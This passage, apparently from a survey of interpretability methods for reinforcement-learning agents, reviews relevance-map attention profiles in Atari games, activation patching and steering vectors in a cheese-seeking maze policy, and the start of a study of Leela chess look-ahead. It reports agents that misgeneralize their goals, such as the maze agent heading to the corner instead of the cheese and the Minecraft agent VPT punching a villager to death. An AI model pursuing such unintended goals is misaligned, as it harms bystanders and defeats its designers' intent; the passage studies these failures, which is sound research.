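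Huber and colleagues also checked whether the pixels marked as most relevant affected the output. They started with a screen of black or random pixels, uncovered 84 pixels at a time, most relevant first, and recorded how quickly the chosen action's Q-value and advantage recovered. No method did well throughout. Covering patches of the screen generally worked best for the Q-value on black screens, while a method designed to isolate one action worked best for the advantage. On screens of random pixels, all five methods, at their original settings, did worse than a random ordering at recovering the advantage in two of the games. The benchmark did not include relevance propagation.

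### The attention profile

Beylier, Selder and colleagues designed *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* to answer both objections. They reduced each agent's maps to an attention profile, a few numbers that give the share of relevance on each object in the input. They then tracked this profile through training and compared it with tests of behaviour. "Attention" here means relevance and is unrelated to the attention heads of a transformer.

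They compute the profile as follows:

1. Take 50 inputs and label which pixels, or which sensor readings, belong to which object.
2. For each input, propagate relevance from the network's output back to the last hidden layer, which in the Atari networks has 512 neurons.
3. Keep the smallest set of neurons that together hold at least 90% of the relevance in that layer.
4. For each of these neurons in turn, set its relevance to 1 and that of the others to 0, and propagate down to the input.
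5. Add up the resulting relevance within each object, multiply it by the neuron's relevance from step 2, add up the results for all the kept neurons, and average over the inputs.

In symbols, the profile's value for object o is

h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

where N is the number of inputs, k runs over the kept neurons, Rₖ(x) is the relevance of neuron k for input x, and Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x) is the part of that neuron's own map that falls on the object.

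Suppose three neurons have relevances of 6, 3 and 1. The first two hold 90% of the total, so the third is left out. The first neuron's map puts 0.5 on the ball, 0.1 on the paddle and 0.2 on the bricks. The second neuron's map puts 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 on the same objects, and the rest of each map is background. The ball then gets 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 3.6, the paddle gets 1.2 and the bricks get 2.4. These are a half, a sixth and a third of the relevance on objects.

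If step 3 kept every neuron, the two passes would give the same result as adding up an ordinary relevance map object by object, because each rule divides relevance in fixed proportions for a given input. Dropping the weaker neurons saves time and removes some noise. For the games, the two passes use the same propagation rules as Lapuschkin and colleagues.

The attention profile sums relevance over all of an object's pixels, whereas the earlier Breakout curves gave relevance per pixel. A large object can therefore get a large share of the relevance even if each of its pixels matters little. The profile also starts from the whole output rather than the chosen action.

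### Bricks in Breakout

The first experiment compared four learning algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman, with ten agents for each combination of algorithm and game. DQN and its variant QR-DQN are forms of Q-learning, while A2C and PPO are actor-critic methods. QR-DQN predicts a distribution of possible total rewards instead of only the average. All the agents had the same network design up to the last hidden layer.

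In Breakout, the profiles developed similarly at first, with relevance moving from the bricks and displayed score to the ball and paddle before the agents' results had noticeably improved. Later, relevance in the DQN and QR-DQN agents returned to the bricks, which came to hold about 60% of it, compared with about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents. DQN's final score was only about 200 points, but QR-DQN reached roughly 400, about the same as A2C and PPO, so the score alone would not have revealed how its relevance differed from theirs.

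Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks during play. They measured the change in reward as a fraction of the original reward, so −1 means an agent lost all its reward. DQN and QR-DQN agents came close to −1 during training, while A2C and PPO agents stayed near 0. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which covered a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any of the algorithms.

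This is much stronger evidence than a map alone, because the agents played whole episodes in the altered game and the control rules out the possibility that any visual change of that size would have disrupted their play. It does not show exactly what the DQN agents used the bricks for. The network receives the screen in grey, so a new colour only changes the brightness. Brighter or darker bricks might, for example, interfere with how the network detects the ball as it passes in front of them.

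The 60% for "bricks" may also include relevance on the tunnel, because the researchers labelled static objects in the Atari games by their fixed position on the screen. If the label covers the whole area of the wall, relevance on a tunnel counts as relevance on the bricks, and the late rise in DQN agents may partly be the same effect as the late rise in relevance on the tunnel in the earlier study.

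The algorithms may differ because DQN and QR-DQN have a replay memory, while A2C and PPO do not. In a further experiment, agents had memories of 100, 1,000, 100,000 or a million situations. With the large memories, the bricks' share rose from about 25% to about 60%, and with the small ones it stayed closer to that of A2C and PPO. DQN agents with small memories also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so something else probably contributes. Because the size of the memory changes everything an agent learns from, this experiment cannot establish that relying on the bricks made the agents fragile.

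Another possible reason is that the agents produce different outputs. A Q-value predicts the score, which depends on how many bricks are left, whereas an actor only has to select a paddle movement. However, A2C and PPO also train a critic on the same hidden layer, so representing the bricks would have been useful to those agents too.

The profiles differed between algorithms in all four games, as measured by a statistic called R, which is 0 when agents of different algorithms are as alike as agents of the same algorithm and 1 when the groups are completely separate. R ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pacman, with p = 0.01 in every game. The p-values come from 99 random regroupings of the agents, so 0.01 is the lowest possible value. Each algorithm also had its own settings, such as the learning rate, and the test cannot separate the effect of these settings from the effect of the learning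 rule.

### Pong with a second ball

The agents compared in the recolouring experiment differed in many ways at once. For the next experiment, Beylier and colleagues built their own version of Pong so that they could change the rewards while keeping the screen nearly the same. The first version had one ball, with the usual reward for getting it past the opponent and a penalty for missing it. In the second, they added another ball that earned the agent nothing. In the third, the agent also gained a point each time it hit the second ball and lost one each time it missed it.

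The Pong experiments tracked ten A2C agents per version. Relevance was highest on the displayed scores at first, then on the balls, then on the opponent's paddle, and only late in training on the agent's own paddle. Play improved at the same time as this last shift. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (2024), an earlier report on the Pong work, had found the same timing.

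At the end of training, the first ball had most of the relevance on the two balls when only it earned points, and the second ball had most of it when both did. With 50 agents per version, the two groups were almost completely separate (R = 0.97, p = 0.01). In a test of behaviour, 20 agents from each version were given 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both, and they mostly went for the ball with more relevance. New agents trained with the balls' colours swapped showed the same overall pattern, so the colours do not explain it.

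Agents in the second version still had some relevance on the worthless ball and sometimes chased it. Beylier and colleagues regard this as an unintended strategy that the profile could help to detect. But the worthless ball may still have provided useful information. Both balls start in the middle and move towards the same side, but in opposite vertical directions, so at first they mirror each other and the position of one reveals the position of the other. This could explain the relevance, but not why the agents chased the ball.

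The second and third versions differ in how the extra ball moves as well as in reward. The ball bounces off both paddles in the second version but passes through the opponent's in the third, so some of the difference between the two groups of agents could come from the ball's motion rather than the reward.

### The arm and the buttons

In the third experiment, a PPO agent controlled a simulated human arm with 5 joints and 26 muscles. It received camera images and proprioception (readings of the arm's own position and movement, such as joint angles and speeds). Because these readings can be negative, the researchers used the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. They used zero as the reference for each output, where zero meant no change in a muscle's activation.

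In one task, the arm had to reach a joystick and use it to park a remote-controlled car. Relevance on proprioception rose while the agent was learning to reach the joystick, and relevance on vision rose later, when reward depended on steering the car into its space. In the other task, the arm had four seconds to press the button matching a colour shown on a screen, and proprioception kept the larger share of the relevance.

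This made sense because the four buttons never moved. Once the agent had seen the colour on the screen, it could find the button from the position of its arm. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agent had overfitted to the fixed layout, and trained a separate group with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres.

| | Fixed buttons | Moving buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the comparison | 10 | 10 |
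| Training score | 76.4 ± 0.25 | −4.5 ± 12.0 |
| Relevance on the buttons after 50 million steps | Lower | Higher (p = 0.009, effect size 1.31) |

The effect size of 1.31 is large and means that the groups differed by 1.31 standard deviations. The researchers describe the test as a paired t-test, although the groups consisted of different agents. When they repeated the comparison with gradient maps, the average difference was in the same direction, but they called that t-test inconclusive, with p above 0.01.

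The result is hard to interpret because the scores show that the agents with moving buttons had barely learned the task. The comparison is therefore between skilled agents and poor ones, and the poor ones had more relevance on the buttons. A more direct test of overfitting would be to move the buttons for the agents trained on fixed ones and see whether the arm still reached for the old positions. Beylier and colleagues did not report such a test. Overfitting is a plausible reading of the profile, but the evidence for it is much weaker than in Breakout.

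### What the controls rule out

Using the same inputs at every stage of training solves the edge detector problem, because any change in the profile must then come from the network's weights. It also keeps the agents comparable, as in the earlier Breakout study. The 50 inputs for each game came from trained and untrained A2C agents, but the researchers repeated the Breakout analysis with newly collected inputs and got broadly the same result. They accepted only inputs in which every labelled object was present, so the profile cannot cover situations such as the lost ball that paralysed the earlier Breakout agent.

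The propagation rules are another problem. Under the z+ rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix of non-negative shares. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) shows that a long chain of such matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix, in which every column is a multiple of the same column. The map at the input then has the same pattern whatever relevance enters at the output, and only its strength changes. In experiments, the alpha-beta rule used for the arm (α = 2, β = 1) also converged. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) describes z+ maps as easy to read but insensitive to randomised weights.

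An Atari network has only five layers, so the effect may be milder there. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) checked this for the argmax rule by randomising the layers of a Ms. Pacman agent. The maps depended on the learned weights, but too little on those of the fully connected layers at the top, and they hardly differed between actions. If the same is true of the attention profiles, they mostly show which objects the lower layers have learned to detect, and only partly how the agent uses those objects to choose a move.

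Beylier and colleagues repeated their main game results with three methods that don't share the z+ rule's weakness: gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, and blurring. All three confirmed the large share of relevance on the bricks in DQN and QR-DQN agents and the preference for one ball or the other in Pong. The exact shares varied, and the averaged gradients also gave the bricks more weight in A2C and PPO agents. But the team applied these methods to the activations of the last hidden layer, not to the output, so they also don't trace the choice of action. The recoloured bricks and the two-ball trials therefore remain the main evidence that the profiles are related to behaviour.

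The researchers preferred relevance propagation because it assigned more of the total relevance to the labelled objects in Pong, while the other methods assigned over 60% to the background. This makes the profiles easier to read, but a map that only traced outlines would also score well on that measure.

The size of an object also affects the measurement. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in Pong, its share of relevance was higher even before training. Changing the ball's speed is a better test because the objects look the same at either speed. With a faster ball, the agent's own paddle ended up with more relevance than the opponent's, which fits the smaller margin for error.

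Finally, people chose which things counted as objects, although software could assign most of the labels using the game's memory, the colours or the physics simulator. An agent may use the distance between two objects or an object's speed, but the profile has no entry for either. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining the profiles with automatic segmentation and causal tests.

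Few studies have controls of this kind. In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) compared five agents in the platform game CoinRun, including "curious" agents that earned extra reward for reaching situations they could not yet predict. Pandev drew relevance maps at five points in training and concluded that curious agents develop broader attention. But the figures for attention, such as 37.6% coverage of the screen for one curious agent and 28.1% for a DQN, come from Grad-CAM, a gradient method. The paper presents the relevance maps only as pictures, and Pandev did not alter the game to test what they seemed to show.

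### Do the maps help people?

Huber, Weitz and colleagues also tested whether relevance maps help people understand an agent. They trained three Ms. Pacman agents with different rewards. One had the game's normal reward, one earned points only for power pills, which let the player eat ghosts, and one had an extra penalty for being caught. They then showed short video clips of the agents to 133 people recruited online.

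Two of the four groups of participants saw clips chosen at random from the agents' play, and the other two saw clips chosen by a program that looks for varied situations in which the best action has a much higher Q-value than the second best. In each pair of groups, one also saw relevance maps, made with the argmax rule, as green highlights on the video. Participants had to pick the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy and describe the strategy in their own words. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for choosing the one that scored higher.

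| Clips | Relevance maps | Average score for picking objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.5 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Selected | No | 2.5 | 70% |
| Selected | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Selected clips led to higher scores for picking objects than random clips did, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). The maps brought no significant improvement in either task. The improvements closest to significance were in choosing the better agent with random clips (p = 0.062) and in written descriptions of strategy with selected clips, where the average score rose from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088).

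With random clips, people who saw the maps did worse at picking objects than people who did not. The statistical tests were designed to detect only improvement, so they could not show whether this difference was more than chance. The answer key should, if anything, have favoured people who saw the maps, because it gave credit for naming Pacman as an important object for every agent, and the maps mostly highlighted the area around him. Huber and colleagues concede that nobody knows the true reasons for an agent's moves, so the key was their own best judgement.

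Most participants did not mention the highlights when they explained their answers, and some complained that the highlights were hard to follow in a moving video. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good when the highlights were spread across the maze, because it seemed to be taking more into account. But according to the researchers, the highlights were spread out because the agent had not yet learned what was important.

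## Activation patching in a maze-solving policy

The experiments with recoloured bricks and a second ball tested relevance maps by changing what the agents saw. Activation patching changes values inside the network while the screen stays the same, so it can test a claim about a particular channel. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) used it on an agent that looks for cheese in mazes.

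### Swapping values between two runs

A patching experiment needs two inputs, a site in the network and a number to measure, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out. Let x be the input whose run the researcher alters, x′ the input that supplies the new activations, and m the measured output. The network computes everything after the chosen site from the mixture, and the patch score is

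score = [m(patched run) − m(x)] / [m(x′) − m(x)]

Suppose an agent turns towards the cheese with a probability of 0.2 in one maze and 0.8 in another. If patching activations from the second maze into the first raises the probability there to 0.65, the score is 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch didn't change the output, and 1 means it moved the output to its value in the second maze. The score can exceed 1 if the patch overshoots, or fall below 0 if it pushes the output the wrong way.

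Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying values from a run that shows some behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether those values are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the values being replaced were necessary. Suppose two channels both carry the position of the cheese, and the agent can find it using either one. Putting a false position into one channel changes nothing, so a test of necessity misses both channels, while a test of sufficiency finds each one. The results are reversed if the network needs both channels.

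Ablation and hand-written edits also overwrite activations, but they support different conclusions.

| Intervention | Source of the new value | What a change in behaviour supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Zero or an average | The network uses these activations for something | It does not identify the information |
| Patching | A run on another input | The network uses something that differs between the two inputs | Everything that differs at the site moves together |
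| Hand-written edit | The researcher | The researcher knows how the activations encode something | The value may be one the network never produces |

The network at least produced the patched values itself, but combining them with the rest of the run's activations may create a state that no real input would cause.

### The mouse and the cheese

The maze network comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was meant to teach. For example, the agent might walk efficiently to the wrong place, whereas getting stuck against a wall would be a loss of capability. The paper's formal definition requires that the agent's reward in the new environment be low and that its paths be more probable under a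 model of agents that pursue some reward than under a model of policies with no goal.

The network has 15 convolutional layers, 3.5 million parameters and no memory. It receives a 64 by 64 colour image of a maze and chooses to move up, down, left or right, or to stay put. In training, reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 such networks and varied the size of the region in the top-right corner where the cheese could appear, from a single square to 15 by 15 squares. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network trained with a 5 by 5 region.

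An agent trained with the cheese always in the corner square ignored cheese elsewhere and went to the corner. With the 5 by 5 region, reaching the corner earned nothing if the cheese was a few squares away, so the corner was an imperfect guide even in training. When the researchers put the cheese anywhere in the maze, this second agent sometimes went to it and sometimes passed the turning to it and continued towards the top right. In some mazes it reached neither the cheese nor the corner.

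The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path to any square. Mini and colleagues call the place where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate the decision square. In about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression on three measurements was right 82.4% of the time:

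- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when these distances were short, so its choice depends partly on the layout of the maze. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most for the prediction. Without it, accuracy drops to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point.

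The researchers also conclude that cheese attracts the agent more when it is close in a straight line, regardless of the walking distance. The evidence for this is weaker, because straight-line distance and walking distance tend to rise together. They repeated the regression on 13 of the networks, and the coefficient for straight-line distance from the decision square was zero in three and had the opposite sign in a fourth.

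### Eleven channels

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers moved the cheese and saw, by looking at the grids, that the high activations in 11 channels moved with it. Channel 55 is their main example.

A channel can track the cheese without affecting what the agent does. Mini and colleagues therefore replaced the values in all 11 channels with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behavior, while values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were in that other place.

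Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The 11% measures the effect of the swap that is not due to the cheese's position. The two mazes have different walls, and the channels may carry some information about them. Combining activations from different mazes may also disturb the network. The 29-point difference is therefore a better estimate of the effect of the cheese's position than the full 40%. The 11% also shows that the channels do not encode only that position.

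The most likely action stayed the same in the other 60% of mazes, but this is only weak evidence against the channels' influence on the agent's actions. The false position may have been in the same direction as the true one, the agent may have been heading for the corner anyway, or other parts of the network may have carried the true position.

An appendix adds a control with 11 randomly chosen channels. For 30 mazes, the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square.

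| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese was in a different place, which supports the choice of channels. But the effect was still 70% as large when the cheese was in the same place, so averaged over the whole maze, most of the effect had little to do with the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than expected if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. Averaging over every square probably hides some of the effect, because in most corridors the cheese's position makes little difference to the next move.

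### Editing one activation

They then gave the network a false cheese position by setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid point for a chosen square of the maze. They kept it at that value while the agent moved. The agent often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This closed-loop test changes only one of the layer's 32,768 activations.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and targeted each open square in turn. For each target, they multiplied the probabilities of all the moves on the direct path from the start and took the root that corresponds to the number of moves:

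P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

This geometric mean makes long and short paths comparable. On 13 by 13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 for the edit to channel 55. Setting one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0 raised the average to 0.695.

These figures can be much higher than the agent's chance of following the whole path. If the agent makes nine of a path's ten moves with a probability of 0.9 each but makes the other with a probability of only 0.01, the score is still 0.57, although the agent would follow the whole path in about 0.4% of attempts. The score is most useful for comparing interventions. The edits raised it at every distance from the agent's usual route to the top right, but squares far from that route remained harder to reach.

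Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that other parts of the network also track the cheese. This is likely, but the edits were also crude, which could explain the difference. Real cheese produces different activations in each channel, whereas the edit puts the same number at one point in each. Copying the 11 channels from a run with cheese on the target square could separate the two explanations. If the agent still responded less than it does to real cheese, the missing information would have to be outside those channels.

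### Steering by subtraction

A steering vector is a set of changes that a researcher adds to a layer's activations while the agent runs. Mini and colleagues made a "cheese vector" by placing the agent at the start of a maze and running the network once with the cheese and once without it. They then subtracted the second set of activations from the first. In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding it had no effect.

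At the starting square, the subtraction must work, because it is the same as patching the whole layer:

a(cheese) − [a(cheese) − a(no cheese)] = a(no cheese)

The later layers receive only this layer's output, so before the agent moves, it has to act exactly as if there were no cheese. The main finding is that after the agent had moved and the activations had changed, the same vector still often made it behave as if the cheese were hidden, though not in every maze. The vector also worked in other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position.

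To compute a "top-right vector", the researchers altered a maze so that a path reached the extreme top-right corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so. In one example, they added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, and got both effects.

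The cheese results are easier to explain if the vector controls whether the network detects the cheese. Subtracting the vector would then hide the cheese, while adding it would give no new information about where the cheese is. If the vectors instead controlled how strongly the agent wanted the cheese or the corner, one might expect both adding and subtracting to affect its behavior. This evidence is not decisive, because adding a vector would also have no effect if the attraction were already at full strength.

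*Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) describes a more general limit on such vectors. The researchers trained a policy without memory to reach a goal by either of two routes, and it took the upper one 43% of the time. They then tried to steer it toward the upper route with the average activations from upper-route runs minus the average from lower-route runs. The steered policy took the upper route 41% of the time, so the vector had no useful effect.

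A policy without memory has the same activations whenever it sees the same thing. At the fork, runs that are about to take different routes look identical, so the difference between their activations is zero. The activations differ only after the choice, when the runs have reached different places. Poupart and colleagues instead calculated which changes in activations would make each action more likely, weighted them by how well the run matched the desired route, and averaged them. With the resulting vector, the policy took the upper route 82% of the time.

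The cheese vector is nonzero because it compares the network's activations on two different screens. For the same reason, it can only capture a difference in the network's input and cannot isolate a decision to pursue the cheese.

### A goal or a cheese detector

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has "redundant, distributed, and retargetable goal representations". Their experiments support the claim that several channels carry the position of the cheese, that the network uses this information to choose its moves, and that a false position can draw the agent to the wrong place. Whether the network therefore has goal representations depends on how the term is defined. It does if the term covers any internal value that attracts the agent to a location.

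The term could also mean a record of which goal the agent is currently pursuing, but the evidence for such a record is much weaker. A simpler explanation is that the network detects the cheese, and later layers combine its position with a learned preference for routes to the top right. This would explain why false cheese works best near the usual route, why subtracting the cheese vector has much the same effect as hiding the cheese, and why distances in the maze predict the agent's choice.

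In mazes where the agent walks past the cheese, channel 55 should respond as strongly as usual if it detects cheese, but less if it records the agent's current goal. One could test this by comparing the channel's activations in mazes where the cheese is in the same place but the agent makes different choices.

Trim and Grayston (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024) studied a maze network from the same project using saliency maps and pictures of its activations. In a maze without cheese, the agent moved up with a probability of over 80%. But where the way to the corner began with a left turn, it went left with a probability of 96%, so its route preference was not simply a habit of moving up.

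They also considered whether the agent used the corner as a step on the way to the cheese. When they put the agent in the corner with the cheese at the bottom left, it moved down with a probability of about 51% and left, towards the cheese, with a probability of less than 10%. This result counts against the idea, but like their other examples it comes from a single maze, and they did no patching.

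Trim and Grayston found no channel in the early layers that was active only at the cheese. This may be compatible with the 11 channels Mini and colleagues identified, because they looked for activations that moved when the cheese moved, and a channel can meet that criterion while also responding to walls.

### Agents with several targets

Researchers are more likely to find a record of the current goal in an agent that has to choose among several objects. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent trained on Heist, a maze game from the same collection. The agent had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it could reach a gem. Its network had five convolutional layers.

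This network used the same channels for different targets. When the experimenter put different objects at the end of the same corridor, those channels responded at different levels. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made it choose the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time.

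Another experiment suggests that the channels mark the places the agent still has to visit, rather than a single stored goal. Strongly negative activations covered the parts of the maze where the agent still had something to collect, and they faded after each collection. Setting the activations for some arms of the maze to zero made the agent avoid those arms, whichever object was there. The thesis warns that adding a constant may redirect the agent through a different mechanism from its normal one. Most successful single-point edits also needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. It would be useful to compare the +5.5 edit in the cheese network with that network's normal activations too.

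*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a negative result for a transformer with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Linear probes could predict the agent's likely current goal from its activations, but probes on the raw observation did about as well. Steering along the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue other goals, but copying in between 500 and 50,000 weights from versions retrained on other rewards did. The author concludes that the agent has "goal-conditioned reflexes", each tied to a particular goal, rather than a general mechanism that could be redirected to a new goal. That is close to the simpler reading of the cheese network, though a linear probe could miss a goal that the network encodes nonlinearly.

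In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a more complicated encoding of this kind in a language model that moves through a grid towards a goal square. Their probes recovered a coarse map from the model's activations, which encode the approximate positions of the agent and the goal non-linearly. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, but that does not prove that the model used it to choose its moves.

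### The villager under the leaves

VPT is a 250-million-parameter agent that plays Minecraft from the screen. OpenAI trained it on 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe, a task that begins with chopping wood. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) placed a villager in brown clothes under tree leaves and kept it still with invisible blocks. In about 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which took around 20 punches.

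Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, but it fits the definition only loosely. They believe VPT mistook the villager for a tree trunk, in which case the agent was still trying to get wood.

They also looked for the parts of the network responsible for the attack. They recorded 300 frames in which VPT attacked the villager and replayed them, setting each of the 8,192 outputs of the attention heads to zero in turn. Removing a single output noticeably changed the probability of attacking only when the agent was uncertain, not when the probability was close to 0% or 100%. An earlier paper on the same agent, *Mining the Diamond Miner*, had found an attention head that encoded attacking, but removing it barely affected how well the agent played.

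These results help explain why a decision square is a good place to test a maze agent. In a corridor, the agent may favor one action so strongly that changing an important channel has no visible effect. The results do not identify what made VPT mistake the villager for a tree. Patching between matching scenes with a villager and a real trunk would test that more directly.

The replay also leaves out the consequences of the altered actions. VPT samples its actions from a probability distribution, so each ablation would have needed hundreds of full runs, each taking about 15 minutes of processor time. The researchers did let the agent play on with one simple fix: allowing an attack only when its probability was above 99%. VPT then left the villager alone and still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but it got stuck trying to dig through grass.

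### From one agent to many

Jucys and colleagues compare their study to a biology lab with a single rat. *MultiSTEVE-1s*, a 2026 follow-up, provides 140 versions of VPT, each retrained to follow instructions, using the same settings but different randomness. The versions were similarly good at familiar tasks, but in one test with villagers, one version killed them less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%. Agents whose initial weights differed by a single bit ended up differing almost as much as agents trained with entirely different randomness. A circuit found in one trained network may therefore not explain how another behaves in an unfamiliar situation, even if both were trained with the same settings.

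Some patterns do hold across many agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects with particular shapes and colours, most of them in two stages with a different goal in each. They gave every agent a choice between pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen, and fitted a score to each object for each agent. In 89.73% of the pairs held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second.

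Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an agent trained to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Which cue an agent learns therefore seems to depend on details of the objects and the training. Brown and Young measured only behaviour, and their scores would fit either a network that stores goals or one that detects and weights shapes and colours.

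Changing the training can also reduce the problem without any knowledge of the network's internals. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agents later ran past coins placed elsewhere. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that grid-world agents generalized better when training favoured levels where they fell furthest short of the best possible result than when it used randomly generated levels.

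## Activation patching in the chess network Leela

Two chess positions can differ in a single piece, whereas the mazes in the patching experiments differed in their walls as well as their cheese. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used such pairs of positions to study how a chess network picks its moves. The network might compute what will happen a few moves later, which they call look-ahead, or it might only recognise positions in which a certain kind of move tends to be good.

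### The engine and its network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its network has a policy head, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value head, which gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In play, the engine combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), the policy head suggests which moves to explore, and the value head rates each position the search reaches. The search visits moves with a high probability or good ratings more often, and the engine plays the move with the most visits.

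The training games come from self-play, with the search choosing the moves for both sides. The policy head learns to match the share of visits that each move received, and the value head learns to predict the result of the game. If the policy gives a move a probability of 20% but 70% of the search's visits go to that move, training pushes the policy towards 70%.

Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network without search, so it chose each move in a single pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million parameters. Its developers trained it by supervised learning on search results from an earlier Leela network, not on its own games. It is therefore only indirectly a product of reinforcement learning, although the training target is similar. A bot that used a slightly smaller Leela policy network without search reached ratings above 2600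 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players. Later networks are stronger, and *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a newer transformer design added over 100 rating points to the full engine.

Each of the 64 squares has its own position in the transformer, like a word in a language model. A researcher can therefore patch one square at one layer, or measure how much information an attention head moves from one square to another. The policy head computes the score of a move from only two positions, the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network stores future moves in the same way, on the squares they involve. If so, a chess player could check what language-model tools find in the network.

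Leela normally receives the last eight board positions, so altering a piece would have meant inventing a matching history. To avoid this, the researchers first trained the network a little further until it gave the same output with or without the history. The adjusted network was as strong as the original.

### Puzzles and corruptions

Many chess positions don't need look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues searched for ones that probably do. They started with Lichess puzzles, which have a single winning move and come with the best line of play for both sides. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

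A second Leela network, a convolutional one with only 390,000 parameters, served as a measure of difficulty. The selection worked as follows:

1. Take 900,000 puzzles whose best line has at least three moves.
2. Discard a puzzle if the small network gives any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%.
3. Discard it if the large network gives any of the solver's moves less than 50%.
4. Discard it if the small network gives the opponent's reply less than 50%, so that the reply is fairly obvious.

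This left about 22,500 puzzles.

For each puzzle, they also needed a slightly altered board to supply the activations for patching. They tried adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece, which gave a few hundred candidates per position. They kept the candidates that cut Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% but barely changed the small network's rating of that move, then picked the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least.

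This choice largely determines what patching can find. An enemy pawn that attacks the landing square makes a move bad for an obvious reason, so both networks would respond to it. A change that only the large network responds to should involve something only that network computes. That may be look-ahead, but the large network has almost 300 times as many parameters, so it can also store more patterns.

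### A knight on g6 and a rook on h4

One of the puzzles illustrates what the experiment is meant to detect. White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and white then moves a rook from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. The first move immediately loses a knight, and white plays it because the rook can reach h4 two moves later.

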